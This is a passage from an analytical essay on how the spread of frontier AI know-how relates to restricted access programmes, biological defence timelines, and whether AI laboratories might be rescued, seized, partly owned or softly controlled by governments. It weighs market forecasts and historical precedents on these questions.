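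It is also unclear how much harm the restriction prevented. Garrity says attackers are exploiting almost none of the flaws Anthropic has published. Defenders may have fixed the important ones in time, or attackers may have had easier targets. Researchers could learn more by comparing later attacks on software that partners had scanned with attacks on similar unscanned software.

### Who was left out

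The first group included few organisations from power, water or healthcare. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, partly to correct this, bringing the total to roughly 200. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the programme had reached well under 1% of them.

Organisations without access still benefited when partners fixed software that those organisations used. A water company that runs Microsoft's software gets Microsoft's patches without ever using Mythos Preview. But it gets no help with software it wrote itself, or with old equipment that nobody maintains.

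The June expansion covered organisations in more than 15 countries, but the US export order of 12 June applied to the Mythos models too. A foreign defender, such as a hospital, could therefore lose access even if it met all of Anthropic's security requirements.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced the programme with three levels of access, each with its own checks. CNA reports that open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of finding flaws can apply for the lowest level, which covers defensive work. Only organisations can apply for the next level, which adds authorised test attacks. The highest level is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight controls, and Anthropic vets its members together with the US government. Many more defenders can now apply to use the models, although they still need Anthropic's approval.

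### Why biology may need longer

Software defenders have two advantages over people who defend against disease. They can use the same model as attackers to find the same flaws, and they can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. Vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute. Even for COVID-19, when development was exceptionally fast, about eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine, and much of the world then waited longer for doses. Toner's suggestions include a vaccine against all strains of flu, which researchers have sought for decades.

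Suppose defenders against a biological threat need 36 months instead of three. With the same monthly harm and benefit as before, and 30% of attackers able to get the ability elsewhere, each month of delay is worth $3 million. A six-month delay would gain $18 million but leave people exposed for the other 30 months. A three-year delay would gain $108 million, if the developer could maintain it and the 30% did not rise. The case for a long delay is strongest for threats like this, but both conditions are unlikely to hold, because three years is far longer than public models have recently lagged behind closed ones, and cheaper training would let more attackers get the ability elsewhere.

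A pandemic could also kill millions of people before anyone found a remedy. In Commey's model, that would raise the irreversible cost of open release and perhaps the harm from opportunistic attackers, and both changes favour controlled access.

But besides a model, biological attackers need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. These are harder to copy than software, so governments can still restrict some of them after the model has spread. DNA suppliers can check orders whichever model a customer used. Governments can also stockpile masks and improve disease monitoring before anyone builds a dangerous model, whereas a software company can't patch a flaw until someone has found it.

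## Whether diffusion leads to public ownership

The forecast claims that the know-how for AGI will eventually become public, and that the public will own AGI and regulate its use. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, even if the spread of know-how is inevitable. For example, most factories that make medicines are private, even though many of the recipes are already public.

### What happens when a drug patent expires

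A company that patents a drug has to publish how to make it, though it can keep some manufacturing details secret. In return it gets a monopoly that normally lasts 20 years from the application date. Pfizer's main US patent on the cholesterol drug Lipitor expired in 2011, and other companies soon sold the same compound for much less. Generic drugs now fill about nine in ten American prescriptions.

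The companies that make generics are mostly private, and each needs a regulator's approval. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration checks that a generic has the same active ingredient as the original and reaches the bloodstream at a similar rate. It had regulated Lipitor all along because a bad pill can kill someone, not because the formula became public. When the patent expired, competition increased and prices fell, but the drug did not move into public ownership.

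Some governments do produce drugs. Brazil makes HIV medicines in a state laboratory, and California sells insulin under its own label through a non-profit company. Both wanted lower prices, and they could act more easily because they didn't need a patent holder's permission. Public know-how makes public ownership cheaper, but it doesn't give governments any reason to want it, and most leave production to companies even though they could use the same formulas.

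The forecast therefore needs a cause that would turn public know-how into public ownership. People have suggested several.

### Rescue after a market failure

Diffusion might ruin the companies that own the leading models. In August 2026, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders explained how in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, so its developer has little time to recover the cost. The best models behave much alike, which lowers prices, and open and Chinese developers give away models that are only a few months behind. Investors might conclude that the companies will never earn a growing return, and the companies would then collapse.

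Schneier and Sanders want the US government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if that happens, and to split each into two parts. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The computing side would resemble a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on what it could charge. Investors would get no generous payout, and researchers would get civil-service pay. Some of the best researchers would presumably leave, which Schneier and Sanders accept.

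In this account, diffusion does cause public ownership. But so far investors and customers have not rejected these companies. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, roughly 13 times the figure a year earlier, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Customers paid for the better models even though open models were only months behind throughout that period.

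Anthropic could still fail because it has committed to spend so much. Anews reports about $895 billion in computing and infrastructure commitments, of which about $70 billion is due within 12 months. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. The first year's commitments would therefore take all of that revenue, and the total equals about 13 years of it. The company can meet these commitments if it keeps growing quickly, but it would be in serious trouble if a cheap open model halted its growth.

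Even then, public ownership would be only one possible result. One reader of Schneier's blog objected that if the companies fail, someone will buy their assets. Google or Microsoft might want the staff and the models. The open models that had ruined the companies would also weaken the case for a rescue, since customers could switch to them. Officials might worry more about the companies' lenders and the data-centre owners they owed money to, and rescue those instead.

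Kalash suggests ways for governments to protect themselves without buying a failed company. In return for public support, a developer could promise to keep essential public services running and place its safety documents and key parts of its models in escrow with a third party in case the company collapsed.

American rescues have also tended to be temporary. The government formed the railway company Conrail from bankrupt railways in 1976 and sold it to investors in 1987. It took a stake of about 61% in General Motors in 2009 and had sold all its shares by the end of 2013. A rescue of OpenAI might make it publicly owned for a few years, which is much less than the forecast seems to imply.

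### Taking control to stop the spread

Governments might instead take over laboratories to keep know-how from spreading. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that states will want to acquire AGI and stop others from getting it, as they did with nuclear weapons. It also argues that this would have a benefit, because fewer AGI projects would mean fewer chances for someone to misuse a system or lose control of one. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

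The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the US government will move in stages. It would first require companies to report their work and submit models for testing. It would then set conditions on who may use a model and whether a company may release the weights. Classified projects and guaranteed access for the military would follow. Seizure would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred.

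The essay lists four developments that could push Washington further along:

- a model crosses a widely recognised threshold of danger, for example in hacking or biology;
- the government learns too late about a major training run;
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models;
- a rival makes a breakthrough or finds a way around chip controls.

The last of these involves diffusion most directly, and it concerns diffusion to a rival state rather than to the public.

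China has less need to seize its laboratories, because it can already steer them through licences, government contracts and the allocation of computing power. A takeover might also drive away the researchers who make a laboratory valuable. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would consider harsher measures if an indispensable laboratory resisted guidance, a model caused a major safety or political incident, or a crisis broke out over Taiwan. It might also do so if American laboratories crossed a dangerous threshold first, or if Chinese ones escaped its control by using chips abroad. Chinese laboratories already use chips abroad, so Beijing evidently tolerates some of this.

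A government takeover of AGI for security reasons works only while there is still a secret to protect. *Whether governments will control AGI* accepts that uncontrolled proliferation is the most notable way a takeover could fail, because every country close to AGI would have to cooperate to prevent it. If the takeover succeeded, the state would own AGI because the know-how had not become public. The forecast would then be right, in a sense, that AGI becomes publicly owned, but only because its premise that the know-how would spread was false. The government would manage AGI with a small staff holding security clearances, and the public might not know what it owned.

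Attempts at control could also speed up diffusion. The Cairo Review argues that when Washington can restrict an American model without explanation, users abroad have more reason to choose open Chinese ones.

### Small stakes that grow

Kalash claims that the nationalization of AI "has already begun". He points to equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and companies' dependence on government contracts. India's government, for example, may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public computing power.

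His definition is too broad to support the forecast. Lockheed Martin depends on government contracts and needs licences to export its aircraft, but its shareholders still own it. Only the equity stakes transfer ownership, and the government has only talked about taking them in the leading American laboratories. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Trump told TIME in September he would not nationalize the frontier laboratories. Asked about taking shares in them, he said, "I might." Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a stake in the company.

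A government with a small stake in a company would have to keep acquiring shares to own half of it. If it owned 5%, and the company issued 10% more shares each year without giving it any, its stake would shrink to about 3.1% after five years. Even if there were no dilution and its stake grew by two percentage points a year, it would need more than 22 years to get from 5% to 50%.

Diffusion also has little to do with these deals. The government got its Intel shares in return for subsidies, and Altman offered a stake in OpenAI as a way to share its gains. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) puts the value of 2% of a $3 trillion company at $60 billion. A government with that much at stake would have a reason to oppose open releases that cut into the company's profits, so public shareholding could slow diffusion.

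### Control without ownership

Many people who study the question expect soft nationalization, in which the state gradually gains control over AI companies while private shareholders keep their shares. They think a full takeover is unlikely, partly because the state can get most of what it wants more cheaply. It mainly wants to keep dangerous abilities from enemies and to secure models for its own agencies, and it can do both without owning a chatbot business.

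A takeover would also be very expensive. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and at its November valuation Anthropic alone would cost about $4,400 per American. The Cairo Review also points to unresolved questions about liability, intellectual property and competition law. Google DeepMind would be especially hard to separate from Google, which has built DeepMind's models into the rest of its business. And a president can't simply order a seizure. When Truman took over the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority.

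These obstacles would matter less in an emergency. If Congress believed that a company was about to build something that could decide a war, it could pass a law to take over the company and argue about the price later. But emergencies don't always lead to public ownership. The US government ran the country's railways from the end of 1917 until March 1920, but the owners kept title and received compensation based on the railways' earlier income.

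The events of 2026 fit this pattern well, and they involved two companies in which the government held no shares. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its models. Axios (2026) describes this as treatment normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Mint reports that Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November, less than two weeks after removing him, allegedly following intense lobbying by the White House.

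Some of this pressure may be informal. Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that the Justice Department told the head of a big AI company to "get ready to go to jail", and agreeing that the person then changed everything. He would not name the person, so the story is hard to check. If it is true, the government changed a company's behaviour without passing a law, getting a court order or owning shares.

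Soft nationalization would fulfil at most half of the forecast, because the state would regulate AGI but the profits would still go to private shareholders. Soft nationalization also requires a company that the state can pressure, and often there is none once people abroad run their own copies.

### Laboratories or chips?

The rescue and security routes to public ownership depend on opposite conditions. Open competitors can ruin a laboratory only if its abilities spread quickly, while a government has good reason to seize it for its secrets only if those secrets have not spread. Either could happen, but the same evidence can't support both. For example, a very short lag between closed and open models makes a collapse in profits more likely and a seizure less useful.

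Diffusion also changes which assets are worth owning. Suppose a customer pays a laboratory $10 to have its AI model do a task. The laboratory spends $3 on renting chips and keeps $7 for staff, training runs and profit. Then someone publishes an equally good model. Hosting companies compete to offer it, the price falls to a little over $3, and the laboratory's $7 disappears. If customers then order four times as many tasks, the chip owners will collect $12 for every $3 they collected before.

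A government that wanted income from AI after wide diffusion would therefore do better to own data centres than laboratories. Data centres would also give it more control, since it could still decide who used its chips. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, describes an American precedent. In 1921 Henry Ford bid for a government dam and factories on the Tennessee River. Congress rejected his offer, and the Tennessee Valley Authority later expanded public control of the region's power. Advocates now want government to take a similar role in managing computing, electricity and data infrastructure.

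The value of chips isn't guaranteed either, because their owners benefit only if demand grows faster than efficiency. If the aim were control, a stake in Nvidia, which Trump has considered, would be a poor substitute for public data centres, because Nvidia sells most of its chips to other companies.

Once the know-how is public, a government can also build its own model instead of buying a company. Schneier and Sanders mention public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. In September 2025, Swiss public institutions released a model called Apertus, including its weights and training methods. Building a public model is probably the clearest way diffusion helps public ownership, and it doesn't require a crisis. But private companies would still own better models, much as private drug companies sell newer medicines than a state laboratory makes. Public data centres would have a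 similar limit, because customers who rented the chips could run privately owned systems on them.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of nationalization exist, but few people have bet on them and the questions differ.

| Source | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, March 2026 | US government takes operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 | 37% |
| Kalshi, about June 2026 | The same | 40% |
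| Metaculus, about October 2025 | "Soft nationalization" of any frontier AI company before 2030 | 75% |
| Metaculus, about October 2025 | "Hard nationalization" of any frontier AI company before 2030 | 40% |
| Manifold, about November 2024 | US government takes control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 | 37% |

The March figure from the betting market Kalshi comes from PredictMarketCap (2026) and the later one from Octagon AI. Traders had exchanged only 419 contracts by then, worth about $170 at 40 cents each. In April the price fell by nine points and recovered two days later for no known reason. The Metaculus question *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* had only two forecasters, who put the chance of hard nationalization of OpenAI at 12%. These numbers show little more than that some people take the possibility seriously.

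The wording of the questions matters as much as the small samples. Kalshi's question is about operational control, so an arrangement like the government's wartime control of the railways could count even if no shares changed hands. The question on the forecasting site Manifold, *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*, is likewise about managerial authority. The chance of public ownership could therefore be much lower than 40% even if the chance of control is 40%.

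Forecasts for the nationalization of SpaceX, which owns xAI, are lower and cover a shorter period. Webull reports that the betting odds of it happening by the start of 2027 fell from around 11% in August 2025 to roughly 4%, again with thin trading. But in June, Alex Karp, who runs the government contractor Palantir, warned other technology executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the frontier laboratories, according to Fortune (2026).

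### Events that would settle it

Some evidence should arrive soon. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reports that some investors fear a regulatory crackdown by the new Democratic Congress. A failed sale would make a rescue more likely, while a crackdown could increase state control without changing ownership.

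| Route | Events that would count for it | Events that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue after failure | Open models force prices down, a leading laboratory can't pay for its computing, and the state buys it | Laboratories stay profitable while open models are close behind, or a private buyer takes over a failed one |
| Takeover for security | Congress authorises a seizure, or the state classifies a laboratory's main research | The state relies on testing and access rules even after a serious incident |
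| Growing stakes | The state buys voting shares in several laboratories and adds to them | Stakes stay below 5%, shrink through dilution, or the state sells them |
| Control without ownership | Compulsory approval of releases, or officials working permanently inside laboratories | Courts or Congress limit these powers, or users move to models outside the state's reach |
| Public computing | The state builds or buys data centres and sells access to them | The state only subsidises or regulates private ones |

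Most of these events would show that public ownership or control was growing, but not that diffusion had caused it. To test that link, forecasters could estimate how likely the US government is to own most of a leading laboratory by 2035 if open models stay within three months of the frontier, and how likely if they fall more than a year behind. The forecast implies that the first probability should be clearly higher. The rescue route suggests it would be, but the security route suggests it would be lower.
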